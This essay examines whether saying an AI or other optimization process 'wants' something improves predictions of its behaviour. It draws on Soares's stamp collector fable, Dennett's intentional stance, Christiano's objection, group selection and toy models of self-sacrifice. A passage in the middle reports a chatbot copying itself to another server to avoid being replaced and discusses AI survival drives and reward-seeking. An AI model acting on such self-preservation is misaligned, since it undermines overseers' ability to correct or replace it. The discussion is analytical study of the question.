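# Whether saying that an optimization process "wants" something changes what we should expect it to do

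## The dispute and the terms it needs

Attributing a motive to something means explaining or predicting its behaviour by naming an outcome it acts for. We might say that a woman walks to the shop because she wants milk, or that a chess program gives up a pawn because it wants to save its king. People talk this way about one another, animals, companies and machines. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such talk is useful for anything other than humans. Some regard "the program wants to win" as a figure of speech that adds nothing to a description of the program. Others reply that it helps them predict the program's behaviour, and that they would expect different behaviour from a program that wanted something else. A much older version of the dispute concerns whether people who help someone ever want that person's good, or only some satisfaction of their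 own.

### The stamp collector

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, connected the machine case to the human one in a fable, "The Stamp Collector". Some naive philosophers come across a robot that gathers trinkets. They name it the stamp collector because it always takes whichever option they offer that leaves it with the most stamps in its inventory. It ignores dice, bottle caps and twigs unless it predicts that it can soon trade them for stamps.

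Then the philosophers discover computers and work out that the robot is a program running on a processor in its head. The program uses a few sensors to build a model of its surroundings. One philosopher is confused about how the program could be trying to fill the real inventory when it has access only to its model. Another answers that the robot must be maximising the counter in its head that records how many stamps it has. They are all pleased with this answer and stop wondering how the robot works.

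The narrator of the fable finds the counter in the robot's memory, along with a way to raise it, and offers the robot a choice between one stamp and no stamp with an extra ten on the counter. The philosophers are sure it will choose the ten, but it takes the stamp. They conclude that refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter must itself carry more than ten stamps' worth of "stampyness", their word for the robot's internal measure of how far an action would raise the counter. The narrator raises the offer to a number too large to write out, and the robot takes the stamp again. The philosophers answer that the stampyness of refusing must grow with the size of the offer. Finally the narrator offers to set the counter to its maximum, and the robot still takes the stamp. No counter reading can explain this choice, so the philosophers propose a second counter, for "micro-stampyness", which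 they say the robot receives at the moment it chooses, before anyone can interfere.

Soares tells the same story about human beings. For the first few weeks, the humans eat well, have sex and earn money to spend on later pleasures, so the philosophers classify them as pleasure-maximisers. When one human gives a large sum to charity, the philosophers decide that giving must have been more pleasant than spending. Then a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child. Soares breaks the story off as one philosopher begins to explain that the micro-pleasure of choosing to jump must have outweighed everything else.

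He finds two errors in this reasoning. The first is that the philosophers imagine a homunculus, a little person inside the robot who can reach the counter but not the stamps. No such person exists, and the program has no more direct control over a register in its memory than over the inventory, since both are physical things that its actions can change. The second error is explaining choice by appealing to choice. Saying that the robot chooses stamps because it chooses a high counter only moves the choosing inside the robot's head, just as saying that a wall is red because it is made of tiny red atoms does not explain redness.

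What Soares offers instead is a mechanism. The program uses its sensor data to build a model of the world, and the model includes a figure for the stamps in the inventory. It runs through the available actions, predicts how many stamps the inventory would hold after each, ranks the predictions and outputs the action at the top. This works without any "true access" to the stamps, so long as the model is roughly right. (Soares adds that actions count only for what they achieve, which sounds too strict for a person who dances for the sake of dancing. The mechanism can take that in, since the predicted outcome of an action can include the dance.)

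As Soares grants, an engineer could also build the robot that the philosophers imagined, which predicts how each action will affect its own counter and picks the one with the highest reading. The hypothesis that a robot works this way is more complicated, but it is a real explanation, and the offer of ten on the counter tests it. Soares stipulates the result, so the fable is not evidence about any actual robot or mother, but it does show how an observer could tell the two machines apart.

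### Actions, outcomes and desires

Two descriptions of a system differ *operationally* if they predict different actions in some possible situation, even one that never occurs. Ordinarily, the counter rises only when a stamp arrives, so "it wants stamps" and "it wants a high counter" predict the same choices between trinkets. They predict different actions when someone offers to alter the counter by hand.

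A system's *policy* lists what it would do after every possible history of inputs. "Take the stamp when the alternative is ten on the counter" is one entry in the robot's policy. If two descriptions of a system differ operationally, they differ on at least one entry in its policy.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent as choosing the action with the highest expected number. The expected utility of an action *a* is

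EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its number. For the robot, U(o) is simply the count of stamps in the inventory. Two stamps for certain score 2, while an 80% chance of three stamps, with nothing otherwise, scores 2.4, so the robot gambles. In the vocabulary of Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, expected utility is here the objective function and the robot's choice is a maximiser, meaning that no other available option gives the function a higher value. The number need not exist anywhere inside the agent, as a stored quantity or as a glow of satisfaction. The philosophers in the fable go wrong partly because they assume that it must.

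An *optimization process* is anything that reliably pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, whether by planning, as a chess program does, or by selection, as evolution does. In *Optimization* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses chess to explain why the concept is useful. Someone watching the program Stockfish play an ordinary opponent can be confident that Stockfish will win but have little idea of its next move. By contrast, an observer can use the local slope to predict where a ball on a rugged mountainside will roll and which pit it will get stuck in, but will get wrong answers by assuming that the ball is looking for a quick way to the bottom.

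Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimization by ranking all possible outcomes by how well they fit the supposed preference. If *p* is the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, the optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses robustness instead of improbability. It defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from many starting points and keeps doing so after a disturbance. For example, builders replace walls that someone removed overnight, and a tree that loses a branch keeps growing. A ball in a smooth valley also optimizes under this definition, though weakly, since a simple barrier would stop it. The two definitions disagree about such marginal cases, but both include processes that involve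 no deliberation.

A *motive* is the outcome or state that an agent acts for; the robot's is stamps in its inventory. The word doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. Soares and Yudkowsky use "wants" about AI in the same restricted way. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. Soares observes in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but that people might reasonably start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The argument about prediction can leave open whether such a blender would feel anything. The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes the same point in *Why we should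 anthropomorphize AI agents* with the example of Hamlet, who wants justice although he consists of words on a page.

Some desires also depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who desires an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief produce a new desire to go to Main Street. This new desire is *instrumental*, because the person has it only as a means to something else they desire. The chain of desires can't go back forever, so some must be *ultimate*, held for their own sake. An ultimate desire motivates an act if it is part of the reasoning that leads to the act. The mother in the fable wants to reach the road because she wants her child to live. Her desire for the child to live may be ultimate, or she may have it only because she wants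 to avoid grief.

### Three claims about wanting

People who argue over whether a machine "really wants" something are often defending or attacking different claims.

One claim is that saying "it wants X" adds to the explanation given by a complete account of the mechanism. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects this claim in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). A computer follows simple instructions, and Fortnow thinks that our inability to understand a complicated program is no evidence that the program has desires. He writes that treating such systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

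A different claim is that attributing *some* goal to a system predicts its behaviour better than attributing none. This is false for many systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cites the driver who says that the car didn't want to start this morning, and Yudkowsky cites a coin that always comes up heads, for which "it wants heads" is just a longer way of saying "it comes up heads". Yudkowsky's criterion is that stating what a system wants and how capable it is must shorten the description of what it then does by more than the length of the statement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds that current AI systems meet this criterion. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the group remarks that engineers at the leading laboratories speak of their models' motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". Goedecke agrees, and points to AI agents that divided themselves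 into planners and executors during a break-in at the company Hugging Face. However, most of his case explains behaviour after the event, which is weaker support than a forecast.

The remaining claim is that attributing one goal rather than another leads to different predictions. Soares gives the example of aliens watching early humans. The aliens might have said that humans were acting to maximise the spread of their genes, but the hypothesis that humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends would have fitted much the same behaviour. Humans later invented birth control, which fits only the second hypothesis.

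Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. Fortnow could be right that goals add nothing to a complete account while the AI Futures Project is right that they improve predictions, because nobody who predicts a large model has a complete account of it. Yudkowsky concedes that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine and do without goals. Talk of wanting would not make such a mind's predictions more accurate, but it might still explain something to it, such as what two chess programs with very different code have in common. For the coin, "it wants heads" and "it wants tails" predict opposite results, so the choice of goal matters even though neither improves on the plain description. In a two-player game without draws, knowing that the opponent has a goal helps, but "wants to win" and "wants me to lose" predict the same moves.

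A dispute in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) shows what happens when people do not separate the claims. In a 2025 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced, and concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". In response, the article cites transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which researchers had told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs. Hinton said that he had relied on a document from the AI company Anthropic, so the transcripts may not cover the case he meant. The instruction suggests that the chatbot had a different goal, which is a poor reason to stop talking about goals. If the replacement would do more for renewable energy, we should expect a chatbot that wants to survive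 to copy itself, but not one that wants to advance renewable energy.

In his reply to the magazine, Hinton describes survival as an instrumental desire, which any sufficiently intelligent agent would derive from the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that agents would derive it this way, since a person who goes to fetch someone a coffee does not begin by accumulating resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that survival has to come first, because only a system that must keep its own precarious body going would care about anything. He also makes a prediction about behaviour, that a robot like this might put off a task for fear of overheating.

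Much of the wider argument about AI also concerns which goals to attribute to AI systems. Eric Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) accepts that these systems behave in goal-directed ways, but argues that they do not acquire survival drives by default, because training selects for performance on tasks rather than for a system's own persistence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), complains that the word "goal" covers both the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-bound targets of programs. He accuses the AI Futures Project of assuming that drives are the only way to make sense of what AI systems do. His complaint does not refute the claim about prediction, since a narrow target is still a goal, but it is relevant to predicting what a system will do outside the task it was trained for.

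Nobody doubts that the mother wanted something, and Soares and his philosophers disagree only about what it was. Their disagreement is operational if, in some possible situation, a parent who values the child's life would act differently from one who values her own satisfaction, whether lifelong or at the moment of choosing.

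## What "it wants" adds to an account of how a system works

Asking which goal the mother had is worthwhile only if naming a goal adds something to a complete account of the mechanism, or at least predicts behaviour better than naming no goal. The best-known defence of both ideas is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which compares three strategies for predicting what a system will do.

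### Three stances

Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this on a small scale when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its maker designed it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, predicting what it will do requires physics again.

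The *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its position and purpose, then what it ought to want, and expects it to act to get what it wants, based on what it believes. As a rule, Dennett attributes to it all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as that a trusted friend was mistaken. He starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards.

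People apply the intentional stance widely. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best, which is why a better path nearby would protect his water pump. Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room to show that the strategy needs some limit. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. But everyone already knew that it would, and chose its beliefs and desires to match. For people, animals and complicated computers, the stance gives predictions that no other practical method can.

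We can say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants, but an engineer who understands the device gains nothing by saying so. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so little about it is specific to heat. Dennett imagines adding an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography for it to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and to check the weather stripping. Each addition gives it more ways to learn about or change the temperature, and makes it harder to use for any other job. Dennett finds no point in this sequence at which the device suddenly acquires beliefs.

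*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that "it wants" adds to an explanation when it groups together cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these episodes and nothing else. "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does cover them. In an ordinary thermostat, one mechanism already explains every case, so saying that it wants something adds no further grouping. This is a better test than complexity, since a very complicated device might still have only one response.

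The hardest objection Dennett considers comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagines Martians so intelligent that humans seem as simple to them as thermostats do to engineers. The Martians can predict every movement on Wall Street from the motions of particles, without thinking of anyone as a buyer or a seller. This seems to imply that humans have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers who can't make such predictions.

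Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords. But if they see only those motions, they don't realise that countless others, made by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. The human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking someone to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home with the boss, and predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away.

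The contest supports the claim about prediction, but only for observers with limited time, since the Martian also gets the right answer. The stockbroker example is better support for the claim about explanation, but a Martian could repeat the calculation with different finger movements and find that the market reacts in the same way. It would then need a way to state what the movements on its very long list have in common, and the obvious candidate is "ways of ordering 500 shares". The intentional stance therefore adds a way of classifying the causes in a complete physical account by the outcome they serve, but it adds no further cause.

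Dennett considers it beyond doubt that behaviour has patterns which beliefs and desires describe. He treats it as a separate, unsettled question whether the brain contains a matching pattern, with a distinct internal state for each belief. The philosophers in Soares's fable confused these questions when they moved from "it acts for stamps" to claims about a counter in the robot's head.

### A chess program

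A simple chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each position it reaches, mostly by counting pieces. Then it works backwards, assuming it will always pick the branch with the highest score and its opponent will pick the branch with the lowest. It plays the move that begins the best line.

Anyone with a chess program's code can predict its every move by doing the same calculations. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking eight turns ahead, four for each side, means examining 35⁸ positions, or about 2.3 trillion. Skipping the branches that cannot affect the choice reduces this, at best, to about 2 × 35⁴, or three million. A person who checked one position every second without sleeping would need five weeks to predict a single move.

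"It wants to win" takes no effort to apply. As with Stockfish, it predicts the likely result but not the exact next move. It does narrow the possibilities, since Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position have any merit. If all the moves were otherwise equally likely, narrowing 35 candidates to six would provide log₂(35/6), or about 2.5 bits of information. Specifying the move exactly takes log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits, so "it wants to win" would provide roughly half the information that the code does.

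Saying that a program "wants" something is most useful after a surprise. Suppose that halfway through a chess game somebody removes one of the program's knights. An observer who predicts its moves by tracing the code has to start the calculation again, but one who knows only that the program wants to win and plays well can immediately say that it will defend whatever the knight was protecting, look for a chance to win material back, and probably still beat a beginner.

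A program that chooses moves by where they lead could play exactly the same moves as one that replays the winning side of a famous game. As long as the opponent repeats the original loser's moves, "it wants to win" correctly predicts the result for the replaying program. After one unexpected reply, that program makes pointless or illegal moves, because it was not choosing them by where they would lead.

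Even the program that searches has a narrower goal than the word "wants" suggests. A reader of Soares's 2023 essay on wanting argued that a chess program doesn't want to win, because it does nothing about an opponent who flips over the board, swaps the pieces or refuses to carry out its moves. It seems more accurate to say that the program's goal is checkmate within its model of the game, which doesn't include the table, the opponent's hands or the power supply. A person who had bet money on the game would care about all three. Someone who assumed the program had that person's goal would still predict the results of ordinary games, but would wrongly expect the program to try to stop an opponent from unplugging it.

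### Fortnow's objection

Fortnow resists this way of talking in *Computers Don't Want*, an essay he wrote in October 2025 after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions, reads and writes a memory, and produces an output. He accepts that such devices can be extremely hard to understand, and cites Rice's theorem. It states that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether the function it computes has that property. When an AI system appears to pursue goals, he attributes this to its training. He is more worried about people who use AI maliciously or trust it too much.

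Fortnow is right that our failure to understand a program is no evidence that it wants anything, since a program that scrambled its input at random might be just as hard to understand. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the fact that Stockfish reliably beats opponents who are trying to stop it, which an observer can check without knowing anything about the code. Fortnow himself says they claim only that we can reason about AI as though it had desires.

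Rice's theorem also supports his argument less than it might seem to. One reader commented under the essay that if we can't work out a program's behaviour from its code, we have more reason to try the intentional stance. The theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, though, and engineers do prove things about particular ones. Other readers asked whether human brains do anything besides compute. If they don't, "it only follows its instructions" applies to people as well, and either people want nothing or something that follows instructions can want things. The remark about training has a similar weakness, because a mother's concern for her child also has causes in evolution and upbringing, and nobody thinks this makes it unreal.

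Still, "it wants to win" sometimes leads to a wrong prediction where the mechanism leads to the right one. Suppose the program looks only eight turns ahead, and capturing a pawn now means it will lose its queen ten turns later. A good player who wanted to win would leave the pawn alone, but the program takes it. Replacing the mechanism with a metaphor does harm here, because someone who had read the code would have foreseen the mistake.

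### Wanting as persistence

In his 2023 essay, Soares used "wanting" in what he called the behaviourist sense, to mean only steering towards an outcome despite obstacles. Language models at the time were poor at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering, and showed little sign of wanting anything in this sense. Soares held that these were more or less the same fact.

Soares argued that a system able to carry out long projects would want something, because nobody can write out a plan for such a project in advance. A complete plan for a series of experiments would need a branch for every possible result, with the conclusions to draw and the new experiments to run. Even chess has too many branches for anyone to list the right moves before the game starts. The systems that succeed take in the results they actually get, revise their ideas and find another way to the same end.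 Soares did not claim that such a system must want the thing its developers trained it to achieve.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the discussion that followed. He gave the example of a system that is very good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" An operator could finish a long project by carrying out each answer, reporting what went wrong and asking again. By Soares's definition, this arrangement wants X, but the system would be just as helpful if the operator then asked about Y.

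His point is easier to see if we write down two policies. For any request *q*, one system outputs

A(q) = the action *a* that maximises E[q | a],

where E[q | a] is the amount of *q* to expect after action *a*. The other outputs

B(q) = the action *a* that maximises E[X | a], whatever *q* is.

When asked for X, the two systems choose the same actions and overcome the same obstacles. When asked for Y, A pursues Y, while B keeps pursuing X and helps with Y only if that serves X. Christiano complained that arguments for AI being dangerous depend on AI being like B, with a want that people can neither set nor test for, and that success at long tasks is evidence only for the kind of wanting that A also has. He accused Soares's side of switching from one meaning of "want" to the other.

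Those who sided with Soares answered that wanting comes in degrees, and that a language model wants things once it has a suitable prompt and a program that calls it repeatedly. They said that whether people can see and control what it wants matters but shouldn't be part of the definition. Another participant suggested that the answer depends on what we count as the system. A calculator doesn't acquire goals when an ambitious accountant uses it, but the accountant and calculator together pursue a goal. Similarly, a model without goals could be part of a system that has them.

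Another commenter described how developers might build such a system. The developers want an AI to work towards a result six months away, but a human reviewer rates its actions one hour at a time by how promising they look. If this training made the AI want anything, it would more probably want to take actions that the reviewer will rate highly than to achieve the distant result. Christiano expected capable models to end up wanting reward, or something that reliably went with it, though he tied this to earning reward in many different settings and not to long tasks as such.

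One sceptic asked for predictions that would separate the two sides, and gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that blind judges preferred at least half the time to a novel picked at random from an American bookshop. The sceptic expected AI to do such things without any general drive towards goals. Someone replied that this tests something both sides accept. Christiano and Soares both expected AI to get better at long tasks, so a successful novel would not decide between them. Changing the request halfway through the task would be more informative, provided the system had no reason to hide its preference. Someone who knew the current request could predict A very well, so Christiano's objection is compatible with the claim that naming a goal helps with prediction. But the objection does show that we can't tell from a system's persistence through obstacles whether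 the goal belongs to the system or to the person instructing it.

### A robot with a response and no goal

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that seems to have a goal until something unusual happens. It moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything whose image contains more than a set amount of blue. Someone who watched it destroy one blue object after another would conclude that it was trying to rid the world of blue.

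In a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots the hologram, to no effect, and does so again on every visit. A machine that wanted less blue would shoot the projector. If someone fits the robot with a lens that reverses the colours it sees, it doesn't resist or correct for the change, but starts shooting yellow things. Alexander also supposes that the robot has a module with human intelligence that can observe what the laser does but not control it. The module might come to believe that it was on a mission against blue, and be puzzled by its own behaviour after the lens went on.

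The robot fails Soares's test because it never finds another way to reduce the amount of blue. It also fails the test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* because a single rule about pixels covers everything it does. One could keep the attribution by saying that the robot wants to fire whenever its camera registers blue. But some goal can be found to fit any behaviour, and this one only restates the program, so it adds no predictions. The original attribution did add predictions, about the projector and the lens, but they were false.

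### Purposes ascribed to evolution

Natural selection is a harder case because it is an optimization process. It has produced eyes and wings from many different starting points, but it cannot foresee or plan. In the mid-twentieth century, some biologists made predictions about it that would have been more appropriate for something that plans.

The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards held that animals commonly sacrifice some of their own reproduction to keep the local group from outgrowing what its surroundings can support. Tooby (2023) writes in *On the False Allure of Group Selection* that similar thinking spread to anthropology, where Marvin Harris explained warfare and male supremacy as forms of population control that had evolved for the good of the group. Someone managing foxes and rabbits would sensibly choose restraint, since foxes that eat all the rabbits will starve.

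In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky explains why selection rarely produces it. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they spare don't go only to foxes that carry genes for restraint. Unrestrained foxes eat them too, and leave more offspring. Restraint can spread only if

C/B < F_ST,

where C is the cost to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours who benefit. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, interprets the quantity on the right more generally, as the share of the variation in a trait that lies between groups instead of within them. If restraint costs 5% of an animal's fitness and gives its neighbours a benefit worth 50%, that share has to exceed one tenth.

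Yudkowsky describes a simulation that shows how strict the conditions are for group selection to sustain altruism. Altruists lose 3% of their fitness, groups made up entirely of altruists do twice as well as selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of those that die. Altruists and selfish individuals coexist under these conditions, but doubling either the group size or the fitness loss lets selfish individuals take over completely. The decisive evidence, however, came from the field, where biologists did not find the restraint they had expected and predator and prey populations often crash. Goodnight, who is much more favourable to group selection, also considers Wynne-Edwards's account of self-regulating populations a dismal failure.

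Michael Wade then imposed group selection in the laboratory on many separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* (*Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, 1976). Every 37 days he counted the adults and chose which populations would found the next set, favouring large populations in one treatment and small ones in another. Control populations showed what selection among individuals would do without this choice. The beetles from a chosen population founded new populations together, without mixing with beetles from elsewhere, which Goodnight thinks is one reason the selection worked so well. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

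Yudkowsky writes that the small populations stayed small because the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of showing the peaceful restraint that wishful biologists would have expected. Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, could not find this result in Wade's paper, and the paper's figures are more mixed. On average, adults in the small populations ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls did, but the small populations varied significantly among themselves on five of the nine traits Wade measured. In some of them cannibalism was more common than in the controls, while in others the beetles took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. The paper doesn't appear to report that adults singled out female larvae. However, Goldsby and colleagues summarise the work as showing more cannibalism under selection for small groups and less under selection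 for large ones.

Group selection can work. All twelve of the laboratory studies that Goodnight lists found a significant response to it, in traits as varied as egg production in hens and leaf area in thale cress. Wade's procedure for small populations selected them by the number of adults alive on the thirty-seventh day. Eating eggs, growing slowly and laying fewer eggs all reduced that number, and he saw each of them in some population, so the experiment doesn't show that group selection always leads to cannibalism. An observer who said that the procedure "wanted" small populations would have predicted their size correctly. The further prediction that the populations would become small through restraint came from imagining what a considerate planner would do.

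Selection also differs here from the chess program, whose exact moves are just as hard to foresee. The program can give up a pawn to prevent a checkmate six turns away because its search has already reached that checkmate. Selection has no such search, so it cannot make foxes breed less this year to prevent a famine next year, unless restraint already leaves more descendants for some other reason. To say that a system wants something is to predict that it will choose means by their expected results, including means it has never used. That prediction is reasonable for a system that searches through consequences, but not for one that repeats a response or keeps whatever has multiplied in the past, even if all three have produced the same outcome so far.

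The distinction matters for people too. Selection among earlier parents may explain why the mother in Soares's fable cares about her child, but that doesn't mean her motive is to spread her genes. If mothers were motivated that way, we would expect an adoptive mother to stay on the pavement instead of going to help her child.

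## Three agents that could die to save others

Soares and the philosophers agree that the mother would run into the road, so watching her do it cannot settle their argument. We can use a simpler case to calculate when a different motive leads to a different action. Suppose five strangers are about to die. An agent can rescue them and certainly die, or stay where it is and live another 40 years.

### What each agent counts

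A *direct-value agent* counts lives. Say that it gives each stranger's life a value of 1 and its own a value of 3. It chooses the action *a* with the highest

D(a) = E[N + 3L | a],

where N is the number of strangers who survive, and L is 1 if the agent survives and 0 if it dies. The agent may have feelings about the choice, but they don't appear in the formula.

A *momentary-satisfaction agent* chooses the action with the highest

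M(a) = S₀(a),

where S₀(a) is the satisfaction it feels at the instant of choosing *a*. Suppose that choosing the rescue feels like +10 and choosing to stay feels like −2.

A *lifetime-satisfaction agent* has the same feelings at that instant, but it adds the satisfaction of all its later years:

T(a) = S₀(a) + E[S₁ + S₂ + … + S_n | a],

where *n* is the number of years it will live after choosing *a*. If it rescues the strangers, there are no later years. If it stays, each year brings 5 units of contentment, less 2 units of guilt about the people it left to die.

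The three agents therefore compare these numbers:

- Direct-value: 5 for the rescue, 3 for staying.
- Momentary-satisfaction: 10 for the rescue, −2 for staying.
- Lifetime-satisfaction: 10 for the rescue, −2 + 40 × (5 − 2) = 118 for staying.

The direct-value agent and the momentary-satisfaction agent die, and the lifetime-satisfaction agent stays. (Lives and units of satisfaction are on different scales, so only comparisons within one agent mean anything.)

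The momentary agent cares only about its own satisfaction, yet it gives up 40 good years for one good instant. This choice doesn't show courage, because the agent's formula gives later years no weight and so doesn't count death as a loss. It would make the same choice with 400 years of bliss ahead of it. The direct-value agent does count its death as a loss, but accepts it because it values five strangers' lives more.

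The two satisfaction agents differ only in how much weight they give to the future, and there are agents in between. Suppose an agent values each year's satisfaction at a fixed fraction *d* of what it would be worth a year earlier. Staying is then worth −2 + 3(d + d² + … + d⁴⁰). If *d* is 0.9, staying is worth about 24.6 and the agent stays. If *d* is 0.7, it is worth about 5 and the agent dies. The switch happens at almost exactly 0.8. The lifetime agent stays alive because of a kind of prudence that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. People who value their own happiness above all usually understand that chasing pleasure in the very short term is a poor way to get the most of it overall.

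Real people may not discount at a constant rate. George Ainslie (2006), in *Motivation must be momentary*, cites a large body of research on humans and other animals in which the value of a reward falls along a hyperbolic curve, which gives disproportionate weight to imminent rewards. One simple curve of this type divides each reward by one plus its delay in years. For an agent that discounts this way, the rescue is worth 10 at the moment of choice and staying is worth about 7.9, so it chooses the rescue and dies. Ten years in advance, however, the rescue is worth only about 0.9 and staying about 4.3, so the agent would rather stay and has a reason to avoid places where strangers might need rescuing. The direct-value agent has no such reason, because it values five lives above its own however far off the choice is.

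### Selfish agents that die and altruists that don't

Small changes to the numbers reverse these results. If the direct-value agent values its own life at 6, it compares 5 with 6 and stays. It still cares about strangers for their own sake and would die for seven of them.

If the lifetime agent's guilt is 6 units a year instead of 2, each later year is worth −1 and staying is worth −2 − 40 = −42. That is less than the 10 it would get from the rescue, so the agent dies. Any guilt above 4.7 units a year leads to the same choice. An old agent with the original 2 units of guilt and only three years left to live also chooses the rescue, because staying is worth only 7.

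Beliefs matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes a soldier who chooses a painful death to save his comrades. One explanation it offers hedonists is that the soldier expects a joyful afterlife. A lifetime agent that sees a 10% chance of an afterlife worth 2,000 units would value the rescue at 10 + 200 = 210, well above 118, so it now dies to save the others even though its motive hasn't changed.

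People who believe that everyone is ultimately selfish often use guilt to explain self-sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, perhaps because he believes he couldn't live with himself otherwise. This soldier is the lifetime agent with heavy guilt. The article accepts that some soldiers may be like this but sees no reason to think all are. It adds that the soldier's guilt might depend on a desire to do what is right, and that this desire need not be about himself.

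Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, makes a similar objection to a story about Abraham Lincoln, which he warns may be apocryphal. Lincoln stopped a coach to lift some piglets out of the mud, then told a fellow passenger that he had acted selfishly, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg replies that leaving the piglets would not have disturbed Lincoln's peace of mind if he had been indifferent to them.

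Feinberg may well be right about Lincoln, but his argument doesn't show that the guilt-ridden lifetime agent is impossible. An engineer could build an agent that feels bad for years after leaving people to die, and that makes every choice to minimise that feeling. Its guilt would come from how it was built, not from any desire for them to live. To find out which kind of agent Lincoln was, we would have to know what he would have done if he could have had peace of mind without helping the pigs.

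"Selfish" and "altruistic" are therefore poor predictors of self-sacrifice unless we also know how much the agent values each thing, what it believes, and how long it expects to live. An unselfish death also doesn't have to be altruistic. Feinberg thinks that people have sacrificed themselves to injure others as often as to save them. A direct-value agent that values each of five enemies at −1 scores 3 − 5 = −2 if everyone lives and 0 if it dies killing them, so it chooses to die killing them.

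The article on egoism contrasts the soldier on the grenade with one who pushes someone else onto it to save himself. Most of us would call the first man unselfish and the second selfish, even though both did what they most wanted. But the direct-value agent would also push someone if it could. Four strangers and the agent would then survive, for a score of 7, compared with 5 if it sacrificed itself. It values other people's lives for their own sake, but its formula has no term for how a death comes about. We would have to attribute a further value to it to predict that it would refuse.

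### Offers that separate the agents

When guilt is 6 units a year, all three agents die for the five strangers, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. Asking what they felt might not help either, since a direct-value agent could feel the same satisfaction as the others. Feinberg borrows William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. We can tell whether satisfaction is the purpose or a by-product only by changing the situation so that satisfaction and saving lives no longer go together.

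Suppose someone offers each agent a pill that makes choosing to stay feel like +12 instead of −2. The momentary agent compares 12 with 10, so it takes the pill and lets the strangers die. The direct-value agent still compares 5 with 3, so it refuses. The guilt-ridden lifetime agent also refuses, because one pleasant instant followed by 40 bad years adds up to 12 − 40 = −28.

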